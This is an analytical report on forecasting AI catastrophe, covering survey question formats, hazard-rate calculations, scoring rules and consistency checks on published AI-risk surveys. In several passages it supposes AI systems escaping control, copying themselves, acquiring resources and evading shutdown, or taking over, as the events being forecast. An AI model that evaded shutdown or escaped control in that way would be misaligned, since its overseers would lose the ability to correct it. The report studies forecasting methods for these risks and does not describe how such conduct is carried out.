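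"Quiet" can also mean that there have been no warning signs, such as AI systems caught trying to escape control. Carlsmith recalls someone who let observations raise their concern but let only theoretical arguments lower it. This breaks the rule that a forecaster's current probability must equal the average of their possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% and sees a 25% chance of a warning sign that would double that estimate to 40%. If no sign appears, the estimate must drop to (0.20 − 0.25 × 0.40)/0.75 ≈ 13%. A forecaster who thinks dangerous AI would behave well until the last moment can reasonably ignore the absence of signs, but should also give little weight to most signs that do appear.

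Another difficulty is that people can only observe histories in which humans survived. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) argues that this makes us underestimate the risk of disasters such as asteroid impacts. Suppose a disaster had a 10% chance of striking in the distant past, and that humans would have evolved in only 20% of the cases in which it struck but in all of the cases in which it didn't. Among the worlds that contain humans, the share with the disaster in their past is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90) = 2.2%, well below the true probability of 10%. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) disputes that this effect biases estimates from the historical record.

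A forecaster who starts with a never share of 60%, and a hazard of 10% a year otherwise, should raise the never share to about 80% after a quiet decade. In advance, the probability of such a decade is 74.7%, and the never share falls to zero if the catastrophe happens. Under the martingale rule, the average over both cases must equal today's 60%, and 0.747 × 80.3% = 60%. If survivors left the never share at 60% on the grounds that they were bound to see a quiet decade, the average would be only 0.747 × 60% = 45%. The survivors should therefore become more confident, even though a catastrophe would have left nobody to revise the forecast.

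## How to ask for these forecasts and how to score them

The calculations so far take a forecaster's numbers as given, but those numbers depend on the question's wording. Some wordings also leave no way to answer "never." Survey designers can choose among five formats.

| Format | Example | What the answers give | Where people go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by fixed years | How likely is a catastrophe by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100? | Points on the cumulative curve, however low the risk | Some give the chance for each period instead of the running total |
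| Year for fixed probabilities | In what year does the probability reach 10%, 50% and 90%? | Dates, for an event that the respondent thinks is nearly certain | Anyone with an eventual probability below 90% has no truthful last answer |
| The same, with a "never" box | As above, or tick "never" | Dates, plus rough limits on the never share | Analysts leave the ticks out of the averages |
| Whether, then when | How likely is it by 2100? If it happens by then, when? | A horizon probability and conditional timing | Readers drop the "if" or take "not by 2100" to mean "never" |
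| Hazard per interval | If there has been none by 2040, how likely is one in the 2040s? | The hazard itself | Small chances are hard to judge, and the errors add up |

### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has compared the first two formats since 2016. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The two formats produced different answers on every prediction question, although they should agree because both pick out points on the same cumulative curve. In an example from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the researchers said AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify images by 2020, but when asked about 2026, they also said 50%.

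In a 2023 survey, the organisers randomly assigned each participant to give either the number of years until an event reached a set probability or the probability of the event within a set number of years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the forecast for machines doing every task reached 50% after 17 years among people who gave years, and after 34 years among people who gave probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar result from a 2019 survey, in which timelines were 57% shorter when the probabilities were set and people gave years.

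The format also changes the shape of the hazard. Adamczewski published the median raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting, and we calculated the hazards from them.

| Format | Median answers | Hazard per year in each interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 2.1%, then 3.9%, then 5.4% |
| Fixed years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 | 1.1%, then 2.5%, then 1.7% |

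In the first row, for example, the cumulative hazard rises from −ln(0.90) = 0.105 at year 5 to −ln(0.50) = 0.693 at year 20, an average of 0.588/15 = 3.9% a year. The hazard keeps rising in the first row but rises and then falls in the second. Only the second group's answers would suggest a time of perils, although people were assigned to the groups at random. Part of the reason for the difference may be that asking for the 90% date assumes the probability gets that high.

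Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted both equally. The dates are now of historical interest, since the researchers gave them before most of the recent progress in AI.

The description of the event can matter even more than the format. The 2023 organisers also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is nearly the same as being able to do every task. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks but not until 2116 for occupations.

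For an unlikely catastrophe, it is better to ask for the probability by fixed years than for the year at fixed probabilities. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance of ever happening can name a date for 10% but not for 50% or 90%. Fixed years work at any level of risk, though respondents still make mistakes. In the 2023 survey, 196 of the 2,778 participants gave lower probabilities for later dates, which is impossible for a cumulative probability. Seven of those 196 gave answers that added up to 100%, as if they were dividing the probability among the dates.

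Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two ways. Their estimates were almost six orders of magnitude lower when they first saw example odds of other rare events.

### A box for "never"

In a survey run in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people, mostly AI researchers, when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They received 170 replies. For each of three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), respondents chose a year up to 5000 or ticked a box for "never." Two (1.2%) ticked "never" for the 10% date, seven (4.1%) for the 50% date and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% date.

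A respondent who ticks the box for the 90% date thinks the probability never reaches 90%, so their never share is above 10%. This doesn't mean they think such machines will never exist. We can use these ticks to put limits on the group's average never share, assuming that answers were coherent and anyone who ticked the box for a lower probability also ticked it for the higher ones.

| Boxes ticked | People | Never share |
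|---|---|---|
| None | 142 | 0% to 10% |
| 90% only | 21 | 10% to 50% |
| 50% and 90% | 5 | 50% to 90% |
| All three | 2 | 90% to 100% |

The lowest possible average is (21 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.9)/170 = 3.8%. The highest is (142 × 0.1 + 21 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.9 + 2 × 1)/170 = 18%. Respondents were told to assume no major disruption to science, so neither figure includes the chance that a war permanently stops AI research.

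Müller and Bostrom reported the "never" ticks separately and left them out of their averages, which probably makes their median of 2075 for the 90% date too early. If we treat "never" as later than any year, the median of all 170 answers falls between the 85th and 86th earliest, while the median of the 142 dated answers falls between the 71st and 72nd. The difference is small for the 50% date, which had only seven "never" ticks.

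People seem more likely to consider "never" when the form has a box for it. The 2023 AI Impacts questionnaire had no such box, and the organisers recorded a typed "never" or "infinity" as 100 million years. The mean wait for a 90% chance of machines doing every task was 457,000 years, so at most 0.46% of answers can have been recorded this way. In the earlier survey, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never" at the same probability, although their milestone was easier. The gap is very large, even though the surveys reached different people ten years apart.

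Answers may be inconsistent even when a survey includes a "never" box. Müller and Bostrom also asked which research methods would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. About 30 people chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim," yet only two ticked "never" when asked for the year by which it would have a 10% chance of existing.

Answers to a multiple-choice question are harder to interpret. At a 2006 conference on the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years." Someone who chose "never" may have been certain, or may have thought it only slightly more likely than the other options.

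### Small risks that add up

Asking for a hazard per interval avoids the problem of "never," because a respondent can let the hazard fall towards zero. But people are bad at judging hazards and at adding them up.

*Understanding Cumulative Risk* asks for the five-year risk of a harmful side effect from a drug when the yearly risk is 5%. Its answer is 22%, which is correct if 5% is a hazard rate. If 5% is a yearly probability, the answer is 1 − 0.95^5 = 23%. In one study, only one or two people in every hundred solved a problem of this kind. *Understanding Cumulative Risk* also cites other research that found very few people get such totals right, including *The Psychology of Contraceptive Surprises* (Shaklee and Fischhoff, 1990), which studied how people judge the cumulative risk of contraceptive failure.

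People guess too low on average, according to *Narrative visualizations* (2025), but the average may combine two groups, one that severely underestimates the total and one that slightly overestimates it. If so, correcting everyone's answer by the same factor would make the overestimates worse.

With single risks, the error can go the other way. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), people overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and underestimated how often common ones do. If forecasters also overestimate small yearly hazards, combining their answers by computer will avoid arithmetic errors but enlarge the original mistake. A forecaster who writes 1% a year but should have written 0.1% ends up with a 52% chance of catastrophe over the 74 years to 2100, instead of 7%. Asking about decades instead of single years helps a little, because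 the probabilities are larger.

Yearly hazards are still worth calculating from other kinds of answers, because they can reveal implausible curves that forecasters didn't intend. In *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?*, a play-money prediction market, traders bet separately on each deadline. One set of prices gave 53% by the end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2029 and 71% by the end of 2030. If no such incident has happened before the year begins, the implied chance of one is (0.47 − 0.45)/0.47 = 4% in 2029 and (0.45 − 0.29)/0.45 = 36% in 2030. A more than eightfold rise in one year is hard to explain, and a trader who noticed it could have bet against these prices.

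### Whether first, then when

The LEAP panel's forecast of a smaller AI disaster uses the fourth format. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked panelists whether an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would happen before the end of 2050, and then when it would happen if it did. Panelists most often expected cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

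The table shows how the median expert's answers (62% by 2050 and, if it happens, 25% by 2031 and 50% by 2035) lead to the hazards of about 3%, 5% and 4% a year given earlier.

| Interval | Overall probability by its end | Cumulative hazard | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to end of 2031 | 0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5% | −ln(0.845) = 0.168 | 0.168/5.5 = 3.1% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 0.62 × 0.50 = 31% | −ln(0.69) = 0.371 | 0.203/4 = 5.1% |
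| 2036 to 2050 | 62% | −ln(0.38) = 0.968 | 0.597/15 = 4.0% |

If panelists took "by 2031" and "by 2035" to mean the start of those years, the hazards are 3.7%, 5.1% and 3.7%, so the hazard still peaks in the early 2030s.

The 62% is the probability of a disaster by 2050, so the other 38% covers both later disasters and the case in which none ever happens. If the hazard stayed at 4% a year, the probability of a disaster would reach 1 − 0.38 × exp(−2) = 95% by 2100 and approach 100% later. If the danger ended in 2050, the probability would stay at 62%. The panel's answers therefore allow any probability of never from zero to 38%. Superforecasters gave 70% by 2050, which allows up to 30%, and the public gave 35%, which allows up to 65%.

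Respondents can also miss the condition in the second question. Someone who considers when such a disaster will *ever* happen might give a median of 2045, because their distribution continues after 2050. The analyst would then spread the 62% over the wrong years. An easy safeguard is to remind respondents that this part of the question assumes the event happens by the end of 2050.

### Asking what other people will say

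A small change in a question's wording can alter what the answers mean. For example, LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would describe AI progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. When the institute reported the answers as probabilities, some readers objected, including titotal in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

titotal, who blogs under that name, separates three questions:

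- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked the third question, described the second in a footnote and reported the answers as if it had asked the first. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. On average, they should expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36% of the panel to choose "rapid", which is higher than the 23% chance they give it.

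The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores by squared error, under which the average is the best answer, so this panelist should answer 36%. Under absolute error, the median is best, so they should answer 20%, the figure they expect to see in 77% of cases. titotal doubts that many panelists worked this out while answering a three-and-a-half-page question. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

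The institute's researchers asked about the panel's votes because they can be counted, which lets the forecast be scored even though people in 2030 may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Ezra Karger of the institute adds that asking stubborn people what their peers will say keeps their own fixed views out of the forecast. Karger also points out that the report's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agrees that the problem with one question out of 18 doesn't undermine the rest.

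titotal's proposed solution is to ask more than one question. Panelists would first give their own probability for each scenario, which nobody can score, and then forecast how the panel will vote, which somebody can. The same approach would work for an AI takeover, where observers could disagree for years about whether it has happened.

### A procedure, with one completed example

Health economists have a similar problem when a clinical trial ends while many patients are still alive. They often ask doctors what proportion of those patients will survive another five or ten years. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues would also ask clinicians whether a cure is medically plausible before fitting a cure model. Forecasters can be asked similar questions about AI catastrophe.

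1. Define the event, the starting date and who will decide whether it has happened.
2. Before asking for any numbers, ask for reasons why the event might never happen.
3. Ask for the probability by a distant date, such as the end of 2100.
4. Ask how likely the event is by several earlier dates, if it happens by 2100.
5. Ask how likely it is to happen later, if it has not happened by 2100.
6. Calculate the hazards, show them to the forecaster and ask for corrections.
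7. Repeat one question in another format and discuss any difference.
8. Let forecasters see each other's reasons and revise their answers, then publish every individual curve.

The first step needs care. In the ninth wave, LEAP experts gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both models. A forecaster who had expected governments to act on dangerous models could therefore have been right and still received no credit.

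Suppose a forecaster answers the remaining questions at the start of 2027, and the event is AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The forecaster says it might never happen because safety methods could improve faster than AI does. They give it a 12% chance of happening by 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, they give a 25% chance that it happens by the end of 2032, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2055. If it has not happened by 2100, they give a 3% chance that it ever will.

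The interviewer multiplies the timing answers by 0.12 and calculates the hazards. For 2027 to 2032, the hazard is −ln(0.97)/6 = 0.51% a year. The forecaster is surprised that the hazard falls from the start. They expect it to rise in the 2030s, when AI systems control more weapons and infrastructure, so they change the timing answers to 10%, 50% and 80%.

| Interval | First answers: probability by the end | First answers: hazard per year | Revised answers: probability by the end | Revised answers: hazard per year |
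|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2032 | 3.0% | 0.51% | 1.2% | 0.20% |
| 2033 to 2040 | 6.0% | 0.39% | 6.0% | 0.62% |
| 2041 to 2055 | 9.0% | 0.22% | 9.6% | 0.26% |
| 2056 to 2100 | 12.0% | 0.07% | 12.0% | 0.06% |

The interviewer then asks in what year the probability reaches 5%, and the forecaster says 2035. The revised curve gives only about 3% by the end of 2035 and doesn't reach 5% until 2039. This format also produced earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys, so the difference is unsurprising. The forecaster can't choose between the two answers, so the interviewer records 3–5% for 2035.

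The eventual probability is 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.03 = 14.6%, so the never share is 85.4%. Most of that comes from the answer about 2100, but without the question in step 5, a reader would have to guess where the never share fell between zero and 88%.

Step 8 follows the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see how the group answered and then revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the experts gave 18 of the risks a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. Because the study used a single horizon, its results don't show whether the danger is rising or falling. Anyone who wants the total chance also has to ask for it directly, because it can't be worked out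 from the separate figures. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such outcome would be above 1 − 0.9^18 = 85%, but if they tended to happen together it could be much lower.

### Scoring a forecast before the event happens

A common way to score forecasts is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a yes-or-no event, the score is zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. It is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe.

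For the date of an event, there are two cases. If the event has not happened by the scoring date T, the forecaster gets the logarithm of the probability they gave to that:

ln S(T) = −H(T).

If it happened at an earlier time t, they get the logarithm of the probability density they gave to that moment:

ln(h(t)S(t)) = ln h(t) − H(t).

Statisticians call an observation censored if it ends before the event happens, so this is a censored log score. Each year without a catastrophe lowers the forecaster's score by exactly the hazard they gave for that year. The table scores the two constant hazards from the start of the report and a hazard of zero. The first two are 1.05% a year, from Evan Hubinger's 10% over ten years, and 2.45% a year, from the misquoted 10% by 2030.

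| Hazard per year | Score after ten quiet years | Score if it happens after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Minus infinity |
| 1.05% | −0.105 | −4.61 |
| 2.45% | −0.245 | −3.83 |

After ten years without a catastrophe, the lower estimate is ahead by 0.14 in log score, which multiplies the odds in favour of it by exp(0.14) = 1.15. A catastrophe after five years would put the higher estimate ahead by 0.77. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero gets a perfect score every year until a catastrophe happens. A ranking of forecasters will therefore put the most optimistic ones first until then, and there may be nobody left to update it afterwards.

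Forecasting platforms need to handle dates beyond the end of a question's range. Metaculus, for example, allows an open upper bound, which lets a forecaster put some probability after the last date shown. If the event has not happened by then, the forecaster is scored on that probability. With a closed upper bound, the forecaster would have to put 100% inside the range, just like a survey respondent whose answers the analyst fits with a gamma curve. But the probability above an open bound still combines "later" with "never." The play-money market *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* has a "Never" option that wins if this has not happened by 1 January 2100, so a trader who expects it in 2110 should buy "Never."

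No score can test the never share by itself, because a score calculated on date T uses only the curve up to T. The three ways of extending the LEAP experts' catastrophe forecast beyond 2100 gave never shares of 90%, 85% and zero, but all three would have the same score at the end of 2100. Waiting until 2200 would separate those three, but other forecasts that agree up to 2200 would still be tied. If the catastrophe happened, it would rule out only a never share of 100%. A score can test a never share only together with a timing distribution, such as "if it is coming at all, it will come within twenty years."

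The alternative is to score the forecasters on other questions and trust those who do well. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways to find skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve, including their accuracy elsewhere, their behaviour and how their answers compare with other people's. Past surveys show the risk of relying on a single good result. Alexander found that, as of early 2023, researchers surveyed in 2016 had predicted six AI milestones too early, including some that AI had still not reached, and six too late. A similar group surveyed in 2022 gave dates that were too late for all nine milestones Alexander counted, and eight of them arrived before the date by which the group had given them a 10% chance. The group expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, although AI had already done so in 2019.

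The median predicted date was about three years later in the second survey, which took place six years after the first. Someone with a constant hazard would have moved the date six years later, and someone with a fixed date in mind would not have moved it. The drift was therefore not a mistake in itself, but the hazards were too low for what AI could already do.

### Whether the numbers can guide policy

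Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such forecasts at all. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that these probabilities don't have one. They don't object to assigning probabilities to unique events.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use records of similar events, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers." In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the more worried AI experts and the less worried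 superforecasters gave extinction probabilities that differed by at least a factor of 100, and months of debate changed few minds.

A track record doesn't help much either, they argue, because exaggerating small risks barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, reliably telling which is better would take on the order of a hundred million questions with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score, which uses squared errors.

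These numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, the luck mostly cancels. On questions with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, we calculate that the better forecaster gains an average of 0.0025 per question, with a variance of about 0.0025. The better forecaster then needs roughly 1.645² × 0.0025/0.0025² ≈ 1,100 questions for a 95% chance of being ahead. That is few enough to detect exaggerated small risks in fields with many rare events, such as industrial accidents. It doesn't help with AI extinction, because nobody has a thousand similar questions about it.

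Under a proper score, such as the log score, the best answer for an unsure forecaster is the average of the probabilities they find plausible. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally plausible should say 0.505%. That is about fifty times the lower figure, so it can look inflated, but it is the right number for deciding how much to spend on prevention if the forecaster's doubts are reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the average is the best answer, but they also think the log score pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero for something that happens.

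They add that if anyone's forecasts deserve weight, it should be those of forecasting experts, who tend to outperform specialists. That advice has held up poorly for forecasts of the pace of AI, where Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most. It may still be right for forecasts of the danger from a given level of AI, since people who misjudged the pace of progress aren't necessarily wrong about its consequences.

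One reader commented under the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk is also a forecast without a track record. They favour policies that are beneficial even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether those policies should also be beneficial if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions take away freedom. That is a position on who should bear the risk of a mistake, which better forecasts wouldn't settle.

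The risk is also difficult to discuss without numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her 15% estimate techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show how differently people interpret the same probability. They also say 15% is about a thousand times too high for that label, which implies a limit of about 0.015%. If Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody could have seen this disagreement.

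The objection applies less to some parts of a forecast than others. LEAP's 62% for a smaller disaster concerns an event with partial precedents, and people can check it by 2050. A probability of extinction by 2100 has neither advantage, and there is no date by which people could confirm a never share. A government could reasonably use the first kind of number to prepare emergency services while treating the others as summaries of what certain people believe.

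Another reader pointed out that a single probability of AI catastrophe includes a guess about how much people will do to prevent one, a problem that better scoring wouldn't solve. An asteroid forecast can assume that nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but AI has no such natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Conditional questions avoid some of the problem. For example, a policymaker can compare the LEAP experts' forecasts of catastrophe under rapid and slow AI progress. But the comparison doesn't show what slowing AI down would achieve, because whatever makes progress slow might also make the world safer. And only one of the two conditions can come true, so nobody can ever score the other forecast.

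## Inconsistencies in published forecasts

Three rules of probability are enough to check whether a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 contradicts another forecast from the same people, even though nobody can score the 2100 forecast yet.

- A later deadline cannot be less likely than an earlier one. If a catastrophe happens by 2070, it has also happened by 2100.
- A special case cannot be more likely than the general case. Extinction through loss of control over AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI.
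- Conditional and overall forecasts must fit together. If U is the catastrophe and C is a condition, such as AGI by 2070, then P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C).

Neither term on the right of the third rule can be negative, so P(C) × P(U given C) cannot exceed P(U), and P(C) is at most P(U)/P(U given C). Someone who says that AGI by 2070 would quadruple the risk must therefore give AGI by 2070 a chance of 25% or less.

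Published numbers can fail a consistency test for three reasons. An individual may have given contradictory answers, like the 196 researchers who assigned lower probabilities to later dates than to earlier ones. A reporter may have changed the forecast, as Shendruk did by moving Evan Hubinger's horizon from 2036 to 2030. Or only the group's results may be contradictory, because different people answered the two questions or because an analyst summarised the answers with medians.

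### Checking one person's answers

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) uses the third rule to check individual forecasters' probabilities. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics. Each participant gave a probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, a probability for some earlier event, and a probability of catastrophe if that event happened. These three numbers determine a fourth, the probability of catastrophe if the event does not happen.

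A concerned participant with the pseudonym Yael gave a 22.9% probability of catastrophe. Yael also gave a 31.5% chance that METR or a similar group would find, by the end of 2030, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and a 30.5% probability of catastrophe if that happened. These answers imply that the probability of catastrophe without such a finding is (22.9% − 0.315 × 30.5%)/0.685 = 19.4%. If this result had been negative or above 100%, the answers would have been incoherent.

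Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to revise any incoherent answers. Only six of the 647 sets of answers were still incoherent afterwards. The researchers dropped these and seven more in which the fourth number was exactly 0% or 100%. By our calculation, a person who picked all three numbers at random would give a coherent set half the time, so a single coherent set means little. But six incoherent sets out of 647 are far too few for luck to explain.

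One skeptic noticed a different kind of inconsistency without help. This participant saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They concluded, as the martingale rule implies, that their current forecast was too low, and raised it tenfold.

### What a median preserves

Most published forecasts are medians. If the same people forecast an event and a special case of it, and nobody gives the special case a higher probability, then the median for the special case cannot be higher either. For example, if the median for the general case is 10%, at least half of the people gave it 10% or less, so they also gave the special case 10% or less. A higher median for the special case therefore means that at least one person contradicted themselves.

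This guarantee does not hold when different people answer the two questions. Medians also may not add up or multiply correctly, even if every member of the group gives coherent answers. Means do add up when the same people answer every question, but a few very high answers can pull them far above the typical answer.

### Extinction and loss of control

AI Impacts randomly gave each participant in its 2023 survey of AI researchers one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the answers.

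| Cause and horizon | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no end date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no end date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second row describes a special case of the first, but its median is twice as high. Nobody saw both questions, so the discrepancy doesn't mean that any individual made a mistake. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because random assignment alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.2 percentage points between the two means, and the actual difference is 3.2. The medians were also 5% and 10% in the 2022 survey.

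The wording is a better explanation. People often judge a specific story to be more likely than the broader category it belongs to, because the story is easier to imagine. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" describes how the disaster would happen, while "future AI advances" leaves respondents to work out how themselves.

But the medians make this effect look larger than it was, since the means differ by only a fifth. Many people answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few answers change. On the loss-of-control question, 340 of the 661 respondents (51.4%) gave at least 10%. If ten of them had given less than 10%, that median would have fallen below 10% too.

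The third row passes the first test because its estimates of the risk within 100 years are no larger than its estimates with no end date. Taken literally, the equal medians imply that all the risk falls within the next century. The means imply that 14.4/16.2 = 89% of it does, and that if there has been no catastrophe by then, the chance of a later one is 1.8/85.6 = 2.1%. However, the difference between the two means is small enough to be due to chance, and some respondents may have been thinking of the next few decades even when the question had no end date.

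A more serious contradiction involves a fourth question, which the organisers gave to almost everyone. It told participants to assume that machines will eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then to divide 100% among types of long-run outcome for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, which the paper calls close to the answers about extinction. But the mean was 9.0%, whereas the mean across all three extinction questions was (1,321 × 16.2% + 661 × 19.4% + 655 × 14.4%)/2,637 = 16.6%.

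Extinction should count as an extremely bad outcome, so it cannot be more likely than an extremely bad outcome in futures where such machines exist. The extra probability would have to come from futures where they never exist. If those futures have a 20% chance, AI would have to cause extinction or severe disempowerment in (16.6% − 0.80 × 9.0%)/0.20 = 47% of them, which hardly anyone can believe. The means come from nearly the same people, so the most likely explanation is that many of them gave incompatible answers. People may assign less probability to extinction when they have to divide 100% among several outcomes than when they consider extinction alone.

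### Every task and every occupation

The same researchers' combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the second milestone should come no later than the first. The gap was larger in 2022, with 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, and in 2016 it was also more than sixty years.

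The paper suggests several reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume no major disruption to science. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and participants also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about when such machines would be feasible.

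The forecast for occupations was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, so linear interpolation gives about 15% by 2047. Assuming no disruption, the forecast for tasks was 50% by 2047. If disruption stopped automation completely and were the only difference between the questions, it would need a 1 − 15/50 = 70% chance of happening by 2047 to explain the gap. The researchers may have expected some disruption, but probably not that much.

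The forecasts for tasks also seem to contradict each other, though less sharply. The combined forecast reached 50% after 27 years for solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as those with a Millennium Prize, but after 24 years for beating humans at every task. These forecasts could be consistent, because human mathematicians had not solved those problems either, so machines might beat humans at every task without solving them. Still, the comparison suggests that "every task" did not make people think of the hardest tasks.

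Organisers could ask some participants both questions and show them any contradiction between their answers, to find out whether people see a real difference between tasks and occupations.

These tests cannot check one result from a more recent survey of AI researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is a preference, so no probability of catastrophe contradicts it. Blake, a pseudonymous skeptic in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

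We also can't infer a trend from this result and the 2023 survey. In 2023, 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. That question had no option for stopping progress, and a person can think slower progress would be better without wanting anyone to enforce it.

### AGI in the 2022 tournament

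The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a four-month contest on forecasting threats to humanity. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave AI a 0.225% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. When the institute asked further questions afterwards, the same group's median was 1% if AGI arrives by 2070.

The condition makes the risk 1/0.225 = 4.4 times as high. By the third rule, the chance of AGI by 2070 can then be at most 22.5%, or the conditional risk alone would exceed the total. (The median for all superforecasters in the tournament was 0.38%, which would raise the limit to 38%, but not all of them answered the later questions.)

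*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar 2023) compares several forecasts from these participants. When the later survey asked directly about AGI by 2070, superforecasters' median probability was 13%, which passes the test. In the tournament, however, they gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100 that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Linear interpolation between these figures gives 42% by 2070, and a constant hazard between the two dates gives 50%. Their median date for an "advanced AI" was 2060.

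| What has to arrive by 2070 | Superforecasters' probability | Extinction risk from this case alone, at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can cheaply replace all human labor, or an equally profound change | 13% | 0.13% |
| AI that Bostrom affirms is AGI | 42–50% | 0.42–0.50% |
| AI that passes a two-hour Turing test and three other tests | more than 50% | more than 0.50% |

The second and third rows are too high for a total risk of only 0.225%, but the 1% applies to AGI as defined in the first row, and the other definitions may be easier to meet. Superforecasters could consistently think that Bostrom will recognise AGI decades before it can replace all workers. They would then have to give at least a 29% chance (42% − 13%) that in 2070 Bostrom has recognised AGI but AI still cannot replace all workers, which is possible but seems high.

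AI experts' forecasts have the same problem. Their median risk of extinction by 2100 was 2% overall and 6% if AGI arrives by 2070, which together imply that the chance of AGI by 2070 is at most 33%. Asked directly for that chance, they gave a median of 20%, but in the tournament five of them gave a median of 46% that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. At a 6% risk, that case alone would contribute 2.8% to the risk of extinction, more than the 2% they gave overall.

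So the institute's conditional forecasts are consistent with each other if we use its direct question about AGI. A reader who combines the conditional risk from one part of the project with the date of AGI from another would get roughly double the superforecasters' total risk. This mistake is easy to make because both parts use the label "AGI".

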